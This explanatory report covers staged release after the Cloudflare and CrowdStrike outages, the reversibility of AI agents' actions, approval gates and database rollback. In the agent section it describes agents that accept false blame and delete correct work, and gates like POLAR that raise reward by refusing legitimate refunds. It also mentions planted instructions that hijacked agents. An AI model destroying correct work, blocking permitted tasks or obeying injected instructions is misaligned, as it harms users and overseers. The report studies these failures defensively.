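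Cloudflare made the permissions change in stages, which made the outage harder to understand. Every five minutes the query ran on either an updated part of the database, which produced a bad file, or an old part, which produced a good one, so the network kept failing and recovering as new files arrived. An internal defect rarely behaves this way, and the team at first suspected an attack. An automated test had detected the trouble within about 3 minutes, but engineers took more than two hours to decide that the file was what they needed to fix. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors. If Cloudflare had released the file in stages, only the machines that had received it would have failed, and engineers could have identified the file as the cause much sooner.

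Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had set rules to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. A health check that counts error pages would have passed this version.

The second outage was shorter, at 25 minutes. Cloudflare wanted to inspect more of each incoming request to catch attacks on a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), it was gradually rolling out a larger buffer for these inspections when engineers noticed that an internal test tool could not handle it. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off through a settings system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered a years-old bug in the older version of Cloudflare's software. Customers with the affected combination of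 software and settings accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. Alerts came 3 minutes after the change.

Each request had a 28% chance of revealing the defect, so ten chosen at random would have had a better than 95% chance of revealing it. A canary limited to customers on the newer software would never have revealed it, because that version did not have the bug.

#### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

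CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches for attacks on customers' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of the sensor to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released detection rules faster and without these stages, testing them with a program called the Content Validator and then sending them to all customers.

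In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new type of rule. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The mismatch caused no failures for almost five months because the tests and the first four sets of rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor did not need to check it. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets, one of which did require that check. The validator passed this set because it also expected 21 values. The sensor then tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

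CrowdStrike said it had released the rules partly because earlier ones had succeeded. But the earlier rules never used the 21st field, so p was zero for them, and their success was no evidence about that field, however many of them there had been.

The company withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, which spared machines that came online later but did little for those that had already crashed. The sensor starts early in the Windows boot process so that it can catch attacks that begin before other programs start, and a computer that crashes each time it starts may never stay up long enough to download a correction. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million systems went into reboot loops. Ten days passed before about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were back online.

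Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, reported Microsoft's count of 8.5 million affected devices. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rules to 1% of its customers' machines and watched whether they kept reporting in, the same defect would have crashed about 85,000. Staging would have helped more here than in the other outages. Cloudflare could end its December outage in a minute once it had decided to reverse the change, but CrowdStrike could not undo the damage remotely, so almost all of its protection had to come from limiting how many machines received the rules.

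### Cloudflare's "Code Orange"

After its second outage, Cloudflare declared a "Code Orange", which gave a project called "Fail Small" priority over all other work. The company finished the project in spring 2026, slightly after its end-of-March target.

Cloudflare's main change was to release settings the way it already released software. It built a tool called Snapstone that packages a change to a setting or data file and releases it in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback. Teams could stage settings before, but each had to do the work itself, and few did so consistently. Cloudflare says it has ended instant worldwide release "in most cases".

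Cloudflare also changed its software to keep the last good version of a file if it cannot read a new one. If there is no good version, each product has a chosen fallback, which for bot scoring is to let traffic through unscored. These changes would have prevented most of the November outage even if the bad file had still gone everywhere at once.

Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and free customers receive changes first. The system that runs customers' own programs had more than 50 releases in one week this way. Free customers bear more of the risk, and releasing to them first won't reveal defects in features that only paying customers use.

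During both outages, Cloudflare's own security tools locked out engineers who needed to make repairs. The company has since set up backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. It also wrote coding rules based on past incidents, and AI reviewers check every proposed change against them. Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped the code behind both outages, which is believable because the company wrote them with those outages in mind.

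A better test came on 20 February 2026, while the project was still under way, when one of its own changes caused an outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to the rest of the internet. Staff removed unwanted blocks by hand, and Cloudflare wanted to replace this risky step with an automatic one. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), the new task was supposed to request a list of blocks awaiting deletion, but a mistake in the request caused the server to return every block, and the task began to delete them all. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that work meant to improve reliability had contributed to the incident.

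The release finished at 17:46 and the task first ran at 17:56, so a staged release could have caught the error only if the pause between stages lasted past the task's first run. The task deleted blocks one after another, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had deleted about 1,100 of 4,306. At that pace it would have deleted the rest in about two and a half more hours. Tuber and Trumic say this gradual pace spared the other customers, but they describe no health check between deletions. A person had to notice the damage and find the cause. Cloudflare now plans to stop deletions automatically when they go too fast or too far.

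Recovery took much longer than the deletion. Most affected customers could restore service themselves by announcing their addresses again. The task had also removed the settings that linked about 300 blocks to Cloudflare's services, and engineers finished restoring those settings at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give the total as 6 hours 7 minutes, though their timeline adds up to about five hours. The November outage took a similar time to clear completely, a little over five and a half hours, but affected far more customers.

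Evidence from after the project is thin. Cloudflare's list of post-mortems showed no new outage as of August 2026, but it also omits the February outage. Smaller problems have continued. In August, IsDown's *Increased Latency* (2026) recorded about 18 hours of delays for a subset of requests. In late November, outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026) recorded a partial failure of the customer dashboard that did not affect cached files or security features, and another outages.live entry recorded server errors in Brussels alone. These problems stayed partial or local, as expected if staging works, but the reports give no causes that link them to a release.

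The absence of another global outage is not strong evidence either. Cloudflare called the November outage its worst since 2019 and said no other outage in those six years had stopped most of its core traffic. Seven or eight quiet months would therefore have been likely even if the company had changed nothing. The February outage supports the narrower conclusion that making changes gradually can keep an error from reaching everyone even when testing and code review have missed it.

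### Urgent security changes

Staged release gives attackers time to act during the bake time. Cloudflare defended the rapid release of its bot file because bots change their tactics quickly, and CrowdStrike built its fast route to respond to new threats as they appeared. If a company takes six hours to release a defence against an attack already in progress, some customers will go unprotected for up to six hours. A delay in updating security settings also counts as a fault itself. In November 2026, outages.live listed a delay in Cloudflare's firewall updates as an incident.

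The outages weaken this objection. CrowdStrike's July update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so a few hours' delay would have done little harm. Google's change concerned quotas. Cloudflare's response to the React attack in December was urgent, but Cloudflare was already releasing the larger buffer in stages, and the network broke when the company removed a test tool that nobody was using. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) shows that the most urgent part of the response, a rule to block the attack, had gone live on 2 December, three days before the outage. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant release is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

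Staging doesn't have to take hours, either. Automated checks or alerts detected both Cloudflare outages in about 3 minutes, and Google's engineers were working on theirs within 2. A first stage of five or ten minutes would probably have caught all three, although a failure is harder to detect in 1% of traffic than when it is worldwide. Short stages catch defects that break a lot immediately, the kind that cause global outages. They miss rare and delayed defects, but a company can accept that risk for an urgent fix and keep the longer waits for routine changes.

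The delay can still cost more than it saves. Suppose a 30-minute staged release of a new defence allows one extra break-in, at a cost of $1 million. If 1 such update in 500 would cause a $1 billion outage when sent everywhere at once, and staging would prevent nearly all of that loss, staging saves about $2 million per update and is worth the wait. If the rate is only 1 in 5,000, staging saves about $200,000, and the company should send the update to everyone immediately. But nobody knows the true rate of such rare failures, and a company that has just had several hundred successful updates will be inclined to guess low, as CrowdStrike did.

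CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when and where new detection rules reach their machines, so a hospital can wait a few hours while a bank under attack takes the rules at once. Waiting protects a customer only if others install the rules first. If every cautious customer waits the same three hours, the vendor still needs its own canary to find a defect before it reaches them all.

The case for speed is strongest for corrections. A company that has just broken its network wants to reach every server in seconds, and restoring settings that worked an hour ago is less risky than introducing new ones. But switching something off can also be risky. In December, Cloudflare used its standard emergency control for disabling a malfunctioning rule. Staff followed the written procedure and had used the control successfully in earlier incidents, but never on that type of rule.

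## Reversibility: what counts as undoing an action

An undo command can succeed without undoing the harm, as when CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty rules but the computers that had already crashed stayed down. *When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore recommends describing an undo by its consequences rather than by the command. For example, restoring a file on a developer's laptop does not retract a software release that already contains the bad version.

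### The planning definition

The exact definition comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions to reach a goal. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, treat a state as the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds or removes. Write a[s] for the state that results from taking action a in state s. The action is reversible over a set of states S if some sequence of further actions π, the reverse plan, satisfies:

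π[a[s]] = s, for every state s in S where the agent can take a

In other words, the agent acts, runs the reverse plan, and is exactly back where it started.

The choice of S matters. If an agent can switch a lamp on only when it is off, switching it off again is a reverse plan. But if the agent can send the command "on" whatever the lamp is doing, no single plan restores both possible earlier states, because the lamp ends up on either way. Saving over a file without reading it first also erases the information needed to restore the earlier state. An agent that recorded the old state beforehand can still choose the right plan, so undoing an action often depends on a record made before it.

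This definition classifies actions only as reversible or irreversible, but undoing an action usually has a cost and may fail. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) accounts for both, using the example of a shopping agent. Every step costs 1 unit except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Taking an item back out of the basket costs 1. To undo an order that has not shipped, the agent cancels it, finds the item again and puts it back in the basket, for a total of 3 units. Once the order has shipped, undoing it costs at least 12 units, four times as much, even though the agent's original action is the same.

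The figure of 12 assumes that the item doesn't sell out before it reaches the basket. If it does, the agent has to search again. An agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed, but there is no maximum cost. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish weak reversal, where some sequence of events leads back to the original state, from strong reversal, where a plan leads back whatever happens. A low weak-reversal cost shows only that a low-cost recovery is possible. They tested 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems and certified a possible reversal for 900 of them, but a finite worst-case cost for only 383. Their tests could not classify another 813. They suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action that lacks an acceptable worst-case bound.

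### A file, a payment, an email and a password

Undoing an action seldom returns everything to its earlier state. Restoration returns the affected state exactly to what it was, as when someone replaces a deleted file with an up-to-date copy. If the copy dates from the night before, the day's work is still missing.

Suppose the retailer charges a customer $200 by mistake and refunds it three days later. The balance is right again, but both entries stay on the statement, and if the customer's rent payment bounced in the meantime, the refund does not fix that. The refund is compensation, a further action that makes up for an effect without erasing it. The retailer can refund a wrong charge by itself, but it needs the customer's cooperation to recover a refund that its agent sent by mistake, so a recovery rate of 80% is plausible but 100% is not.

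Recalling an email can delete the message, but people who have already read it still know what it said. If 40 colleagues read a salary list before it is recalled, the recall does not undo that disclosure. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, the current system deletes messages from recipients' mailboxes, even if they have been read, and keeps trying for up to 24 hours. Microsoft reports that it deletes over 90% of recalled messages on average, compared with 40% for the older version. Recall misses copies that a recipient forwarded by hand, and by default it works only within one organisation. Since August 2026, an organisation can also let approved outside senders recall their messages if an administrator enables the feature, according to Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online*.

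A password published in a code repository is harder still to remove. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that the password survives in every copy other people have made, and that one colleague with an old copy can easily upload it again. Cleaning up can destroy other developers' recent work. It can also point people to the secret, since anyone who still has the old version can compare it with the new one and see what is missing. GitHub therefore advises revoking the password first, so that people who saw it can no longer use it. Revocation compensates for an irreversible disclosure, and it works because a password is useful only while it is valid. A leaked medical record can't be made useless in this way. Revoking a password also doesn't undo anything an intruder has already done with it.

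An effect is irreversible if nobody can undo it or adequately compensate for it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses similar categories and counts an action as irreversible if compensation is possible but prohibitively expensive, so the boundary depends partly on the budget. It also separates changes to the outside world from changes to the agent's own memory, which a developer can always roll back to an earlier point. Most research on undoing agents' actions does not cover changes to the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback, and fewer could undo an external effect such as a payment.

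### Three requirements and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into rules for AI agents. They count an action as restorable only if it meets three requirements:

- A version history or a copy made beforehand records the prior state in full.
- The agent, or whoever is acting, can write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

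A bank's transaction log meets the recording requirement, but an agent cannot use it to take money back out of someone's account. The salary email fails the last requirement as soon as an outsider opens it, no matter how good the backup is.

They build five classes from these requirements. The last column of the table shows how many of the 536 tools in their registry have each label. Agents can use these tools through 20 servers.

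| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because no outside state changes | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also any change to access, credentials or availability | Ask each time | 39 |
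| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, as with disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act alone | 115 |

An action takes the class of its worst effect, and a tool the software does not recognise counts as R4. The class can also depend on how the agent uses the tool. Editing a private file becomes R1 if the system saves a copy first, and returns to its stricter class if the save fails. The rules assume the tool does what the agent asked, so they do not cover malfunctions.

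Many tools already carry cruder labels, which hint at whether they only read data, whether they can destroy it, and whether they reach outside systems. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes, the result differed from their own label for 118 of 481 tools. No combination of the hints can mark an action as compensable.

Their own labels are drafts written with AI help, and the only human review was weak. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI model's proposals in batches. Only 75 ratings (50.7%) matched the draft labels, while 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, which lowered the match rate. Weighting the results by how common each class is in the registry raises it to about 74%.

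The two ratings disagreed mostly about the middle labels. They agreed on 58 of the 68 tools with a draft label of R0 or R4, but on only 17 of the 80 labelled R1, R2 or R3. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, Sufi agreed about one and rated the other 30 as harder to undo. This label would let an agent change things without asking, so a mistake could allow changes that are hard to reverse. Since AI proposals shaped both sets of ratings, the comparison cannot show which set is right, but it suggests that people can recognise actions that change nothing or are permanent much more easily than they can sort the cases in between.

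### When the old state is the wrong target

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether three common ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file work, including in cases where another writer had since changed the file. The first method restored the saved copy. The second restored it only if nobody had touched the file since the agent's edit. The third was a merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. The results were the same for all four test files.

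| After the agent's edit | Restore the copy | Restore only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | File restored | File restored | File restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later work erased | No change, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later work erased | No change, later work kept | No change, later work kept |

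Restoring the copy erased later work in all 8 cases that had any. Undoing also erased later work in a database test. The agent created a table, another writer added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table along with that row. The planning definition counts this as a complete success because the database then matched its original state exactly.

The planning definition fails here because it assumes that only the agent acts. When other people are working on the same files, undoing the agent's action should produce the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted. That state can be hard to work out. A merge can produce it when the changes are in separate paragraphs, but if two people have changed the same line, somebody has to decide what that line should contain.

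In other tests by Waghmare and Sufi, how fully an action could be undone depended on the circumstances. The usual way to undo a commit in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, restored everything they measured after an ordinary commit. After a commit that completed a merge, it lost the record that a merge had been in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered a draft from a rich text editor. A single reversibility label for "close the tab" therefore cannot be right everywhere. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims, so the results do not show how often undo fails in practice.

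### Learning what can be undone

The same problem arose earlier in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A robot that falls over in training needs a person to stand it up again. Waghmare and Sufi point to *Leave no Trace*, a 2017 paper by Eysenbach and colleagues, who trained a second policy alongside the main one to bring the agent back to its starting position. The reset policy took over early if a reset seemed unlikely to succeed from where the agent was heading.

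Krakovna and colleagues, in work revised in 2019, instead reduced the agent's reward when its actions made other states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. An agent that had to keep every starting state reachable would have a reason to stop a person from eating a sandwich, because nobody can restore it afterward. Comparing with inaction avoids this problem, and a good merge has the same target.

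*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists two later approaches, both from 2021. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model to guess which of two observations came first. If the order is easy to guess, as with a whole vase and a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a model to estimate risk, and a recovery policy takes control when the estimate is too high.

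These methods learn partly from mistakes, which is acceptable in simulation, where a robot can fall over a thousand times without harm. An agent with access to a company's customer records cannot be allowed to learn that deletion is permanent by deleting them, so recent work on tool-using agents relies more on labels and rules written in advance.

### Asking before acting

Such labels are used mainly in approval gates, which pause an agent before certain actions until a person agrees. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for an agent that responds to cyberattacks, lets the agent isolate an email or cut off a session by itself but requires a person to authorise wiping data or destroying a credential. The agent must also supply a script to reverse each action it proposes.

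A gate on irreversible actions can protect work even when the agent's judgement has failed. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that users falsely accused of mistakes. The agents often accepted the blame and then deleted or rolled back correct work, so the attempt to undo a supposed error caused the damage. Gating irreversible actions reduced this over-correction by about 72%, but agents still made more false confessions than they did under some other remedies.

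Approval gates can also delay an urgent fix. *SENTINEL-RL* counts destroying a credential as irreversible, but revoking a leaked password is the first step GitHub recommends. If the only person who can approve it is asleep, an intruder may have several more hours to use the password.

Finer classes are meant to reduce approval requests by letting restorable changes through the gate. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in simulated workplaces and customer service. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their gate would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a simple rule that requires it before every change. The classes therefore did not reduce the number of requests. Most of the changes in these tests were bookings, messages and account updates, and almost none of them qualified as restorable. The classes might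 reduce requests for a coding agent that mostly edits private files.

The gate did better on attacks. The other 949 runs contained planted instructions that tried to hijack the agent, and in 29 of them Waghmare and Sufi could match a successful attack to a particular action. Their gate would have paused all 29 actions, while the simple rule would have paused 18. The gate caught the extra 11 only because it treats a web request as a possible leak once the agent has read private data, since the request itself can carry that data out. A company could add this leak check to the simple rule without using the five classes. The replay also cannot show whether a person would have refused the 29 actions.

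There is evidence that people often do not refuse a dangerous action when an automated system asks for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which the company paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, aimed at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's systems, blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is large even considering that the testers had less to lose than real users, because they were not working on their own projects, and that Anthropic was making the case for its own product.

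At the rate in the replay, a person would reach 50 requests after about 32 tasks. A gate that interrupted only for irreversible actions would do so much less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of about a million sampled tool calls were irreversible, or one in 125. Waghmare and Sufi's gate would have interrupted one call in 5. The 0.8% relies on Claude's own classification of the calls, nearly half of which were software engineering and some of which may have been simulations. The 0.8% is much lower than the 21% of tools labelled R4, presumably because agents call the harmless tools far more often.

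Asking for approval less often has another advantage if people then pay more attention to each request. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference must come from users rejecting safe plans that they think are bad ideas, but it shows that people read some of what they are asked to approve.

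### POLAR: scoring the way back

Kang and colleagues built POLAR to make the decision without a person. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the change and scores each step. A person has written down in advance how to undo each tool's effects, and POLAR checks those entries against the current state of the database. Each entry has a weight w between 0 and 1 that represents that person's confidence in it.

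| How the tool can be undone | Score of the step |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| It is reversible while some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it, at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any sequence that scores under 0.80. For example, undoing a change might take one reverse step that scores 0.99 and one compensating step with a confidence of 0.95 and a 10% loss. The compensating step scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the sequence scores 0.855 and passes. If the change also sends an email, the sequence scores 0 and POLAR blocks it.

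Because the lowest step sets the score, many reversible effects cannot mask an irreversible one. But the score ignores how losses accumulate. Ten steps at 0.81 score the same as one, yet if each step independently had a 0.81 chance of working, all ten would work only 12% of the time. POLAR adds up the losses when it chooses between possible reverse sequences, but not when it decides whether to block.

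Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The reward, which measures whether the agent completed the task correctly, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models that did best on those tasks without POLAR got worse in 5 of their 6 combinations. For one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, the reward on the retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. All six models are small or mid-sized and far behind the best ones of late 2026, so these results give little reason to expect gains for a leading model.

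The retail results show why reward does not measure harm prevented. The tools that POLAR blocked most often there included those for returning and exchanging delivered items. These tools score 0 because they have effects outside the system, but customers routinely ask for returns, and blocking a legitimate one lowers the reward without preventing any harm. If the right outcome of a task is that nothing changes, a gate that blocks everything earns the full reward, whether or not the blocked action would have hurt anyone. None of the 1,745 blocked actions is labeled as harmful or harmless.

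One experiment suggests that much of the airline gain came from refusing changes. Kang and colleagues ran a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline system has none, so this version blocked nearly every change. It raised one model's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method, a difference well within the margin of error. If a near-total ban does as well as the search for a reverse sequence, the airline gain is no evidence that the search helps. POLAR's remaining advantage is that each refusal comes with a specific reason that an engineer can check.

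### Harm before the reversal

Faber and colleagues state that "applying reversible actions is safe". This is true in planning, where the danger is a dead end from which the agent can no longer reach its goal, because an agent that can always go back is never in one. Outside planning, an action can cause harm before the agent undoes it, so a reversible action may still need to be checked first.

*SENTINEL-RL* lets its agent act alone only when the action is reversible, and the agent still simulates the action first. Quarantining a server is easy to reverse, but if that server is the only one that translates domain names into addresses, much of the network stops working until someone lifts the quarantine.

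A simple formula covers these cases:

loss = h × (d + t) + k

Here h is the harm per hour while the error lasts, d is the detection delay, t is the time the reversal takes, and k is the cost of the reversal plus any harm it fails to repair. Calling an action reversible means that k is small, regardless of h and d.

Suppose the retailer also hosts outside sellers, and its agent wrongly suspends one who earns $50 an hour. An employee notices twelve hours later and reinstates the account with one click, but the seller has already lost $600. If the agent suspended 200 such sellers for the same twelve hours, they would lose $120,000 in total, even though every suspension was reversible. A gate based only on reversibility would allow those suspensions but stop an email that wrongly promises one customer a $5 voucher, because the email is irreversible, even though it costs only $5.

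Waghmare and Sufi avoid this mistake by placing every change to access or availability in R3, even if one click would reverse it. That is sensible, but R3 then mixes how hard an action is to undo with how much damage it does in the meantime. GuardedAct, the design for server repair, has no such exception, so an agent can roll back a configuration without review, however many machines that affects. Cloudflare's December outage began with a settings change that was just as easy to reverse.

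The chance to undo an action can also expire unnoticed, for example when the shopping agent's order ships or the hold on one of the retailer's refunds ends.

Some reversible actions need no check, because they do almost no harm while their effects last. Anthropic rated the severity of harmful actions in real coding sessions from 0 to 10. To be rated 0, an action must be fully reversible and its effects must stay within the user's local workspace. Anthropic's example is overwriting a scratch file.

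## Rollback: how systems return to an earlier state

Rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state. It works best in databases, because they control both the record and everything they have to restore.

### Transactions and logs

Suppose a bank moves $200 from Ann's account to Ben's. The database has to make two changes, and if the power fails between them, Ann loses $200 that Ben never receives. A database can prevent this by using a transaction, a group of changes that it makes either completely or not at all.

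The database keeps a log on disk and records each change there before it touches the accounts:

| Log entry | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transfer begins | | |
| 2. Ann's balance | $500 | $300 |
| 3. Ben's balance | $100 | $300 |
| 4. Transfer commits | | |

After a crash, the database reads the log. If entry 4 is there, the transfer counts as done, and the database writes any new values that had not yet reached the accounts. If entry 4 is missing, the database restores the old values.

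Härder and Reuter gave the standard guarantees their acronym, ACID, in 1983. Atomicity means that a transaction happens completely or not at all, consistency means that rules such as "no negative balances" still hold afterwards, isolation means that transactions cannot read each other's unfinished work, and durability means that a committed change survives a crash. Isolation makes the rollback clean. The database can lock both accounts until the transfer commits, so nobody can see Ben's $300 and lend against it before then. Until it commits, the transfer meets all three of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements for a restorable action. Afterwards, other people may act on the new balances, and the bank has to correct a mistake with a second transfer.

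### How often to save

Replaying a database's entire log could take days, so databases also save checkpoints, and after a crash they replay only the entries since the last checkpoint. A program that keeps no log, such as a week-long weather simulation, has to return to its last checkpoint and repeat all the work since then.

Saving takes time, but so does repeating lost work. In 1974 John Young worked out the interval that minimises the total. Let C be the time it takes to save, M the mean time between failures, and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving uses a share C/T of the computer's time. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so repeated work uses a share T/(2M). The sum of the two is smallest when:

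T = √(2CM)

If saving takes one minute and the computer fails once a day, or every 1,440 minutes, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 1,440), or about 54 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work then use about 3.7% of the computer's time. Saving every ten minutes would use 10.3%, and saving every eight hours 16.9%. Any interval from 30 to 90 minutes keeps the total under 4.5%, so the exact choice matters little.

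### How long to keep what was saved

Young's formula assumes that people know about a failure immediately, which is true of a crash. A wrong value can go unnoticed for weeks, and every checkpoint saved in that time contains it. Recovery then requires a checkpoint from before the error, so the system has to keep checkpoints for longer than it takes to detect the error.

Suppose the retailer saves its customer records every 54 minutes and keeps the last ten copies. The oldest copy is always between eight and nine hours old. If the agent corrupts some records in the evening and nobody notices for twelve hours, all ten copies are corrupt. The retailer would need 15 copies to be sure of a clean one. Saving more often without keeping more copies makes this worse, because ten copies at five-minute intervals cover less than an hour.

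Operators usually solve this by thinning out old copies. Keeping hourly copies for a day, daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year takes only 66 copies. But the last clean copy before an error from last spring may be a month older than the error. Restoring that copy alone would erase all the good work done since, just as the snapshots wiped out other people's edits. If the log is intact, the operator can instead restore the old copy and replay the log up to just before the error. Separating good changes from bad ones after that point takes more work.

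AI agents may need to keep long histories too. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, symptoms typically appeared long after the fault, so an agent that kept only its last few steps would often have no clean state to return to.

### GitLab's backups

A long history of backups is also useless if the backups do not work. On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to repair a standby copy of the main database. The repair involved emptying the copy's data directory, but the engineer ran the deletion on the live server by mistake. According to the company's post-mortem, the engineer stopped the deletion within a second or two, but only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained.

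GitLab had several ways to recover, and most failed. The regular backup program had stopped working because its version did not match the database's, so the storage that should have held the backups was empty. The program sent error emails, but the mail system rejected them. GitLab had not switched on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers. The engineer had already emptied the standby copy.

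GitLab restored its database from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier for a test system. Copying the data back took most of a day because the test system had slow disks. The company lost six hours of changes to the database, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Without that copy, it would have had to use the routine one from nearly 24 hours before.

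A trial restore would have shown GitLab that its backup storage was empty. Suppose a backup breaks about once every two years without anyone noticing. If the company first needs it after two years, there is a 63% chance it has already broken. If staff try a full restore every month and fix whatever they find, the backup is broken only about 2% of the time. A trial restore also shows how long recovery takes, which GitLab learned during the outage.

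### Recovery blocks

Rolling back a database returns it to a correct state but does not fix the program that made the mistake. In 1975 the computer scientist Brian Randell proposed the recovery block, which lets a program return to an earlier state and try a different routine. It has a main routine, one or more alternates, and an acceptance test. The program saves its state, runs the main routine and tests the result. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state and runs an alternate. If every alternate fails, the error passes to the larger block that contains this one.

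The retailer's main routine might calculate refunds from the price list, with an alternate that uses the customer's receipt. The acceptance test could be that no refund exceeds what the customer paid. If the wrong price list produces a $240 refund on a $40 purchase, the test rejects it and the alternate returns $40. But if the main routine wrongly produces $30, the test accepts it and the alternate never runs, because a recovery block can only recover from errors that its test detects.

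*System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978, a reprint of the 1975 paper) focuses mainly on design faults that remain in the software, rather than just occasional hardware malfunctions. The alternate routine therefore has to differ from the one that failed. Running the same routine again from the saved state will probably work after a brief hardware glitch, but a routine with a bug will normally make the same mistake again.

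### Sagas

A transfer locks two accounts for a few milliseconds, but a transaction that runs for hours blocks everyone else who needs the same data. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a job into a series of short transactions. Each one commits by itself and has a compensating transaction that can offset its effects. The system guarantees that it will either complete every transaction in the series or compensate for the ones it completed.

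Sagas were designed to speed up databases, but they are also useful when the steps belong to different organisations. As Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* points out, a lock shared between systems uses a lot of resources and may be impossible to obtain if the network fails. An airline is also unlikely to lock its seats while a travel site arranges a hotel booking.

Suppose a travel site books a trip in three steps, and the third fails:

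| Step | Result | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book a flight for $400 | Booked | Cancel it for a $50 fee |
| 2. Book a hotel for $300 | Booked | Cancel it free of charge |
| 3. Book a car for $100 | No cars left | None needed |

The site cancels the hotel and then the flight, working backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The cancellations compensate for the bookings but don't fully restore the earlier state, since the traveller ends up with no trip and $50 less. Other people could also see each booking while it lasted, so someone who wanted the last hotel room may have gone elsewhere.

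The step that is hardest to undo should generally come last, so that no later failure can force the system to undo it. If each booking independently has a 5% chance of failing and the site books the flight first, it will have to cancel the flight in 0.95 × (1 − 0.95²) = 9.3% of attempts, at an average cost of $4.63 per attempt. Booking the flight last avoids this cost.

The site can also crash halfway through. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas*, which uses a similar trip as its example, notes that the user might then try again and book everything twice. The site therefore needs a log of its steps. If it crashes after sending a request but before recording the reply, the log won't show whether the hotel booked the room, so the site must be able to repeat the request safely. The usual method is to attach a unique reference to the request. If the hotel receives the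 same reference twice, it repeats its first answer instead of booking a second room. Cancellations need references too, because the site may have to keep retrying them until they work.

### The domino effect

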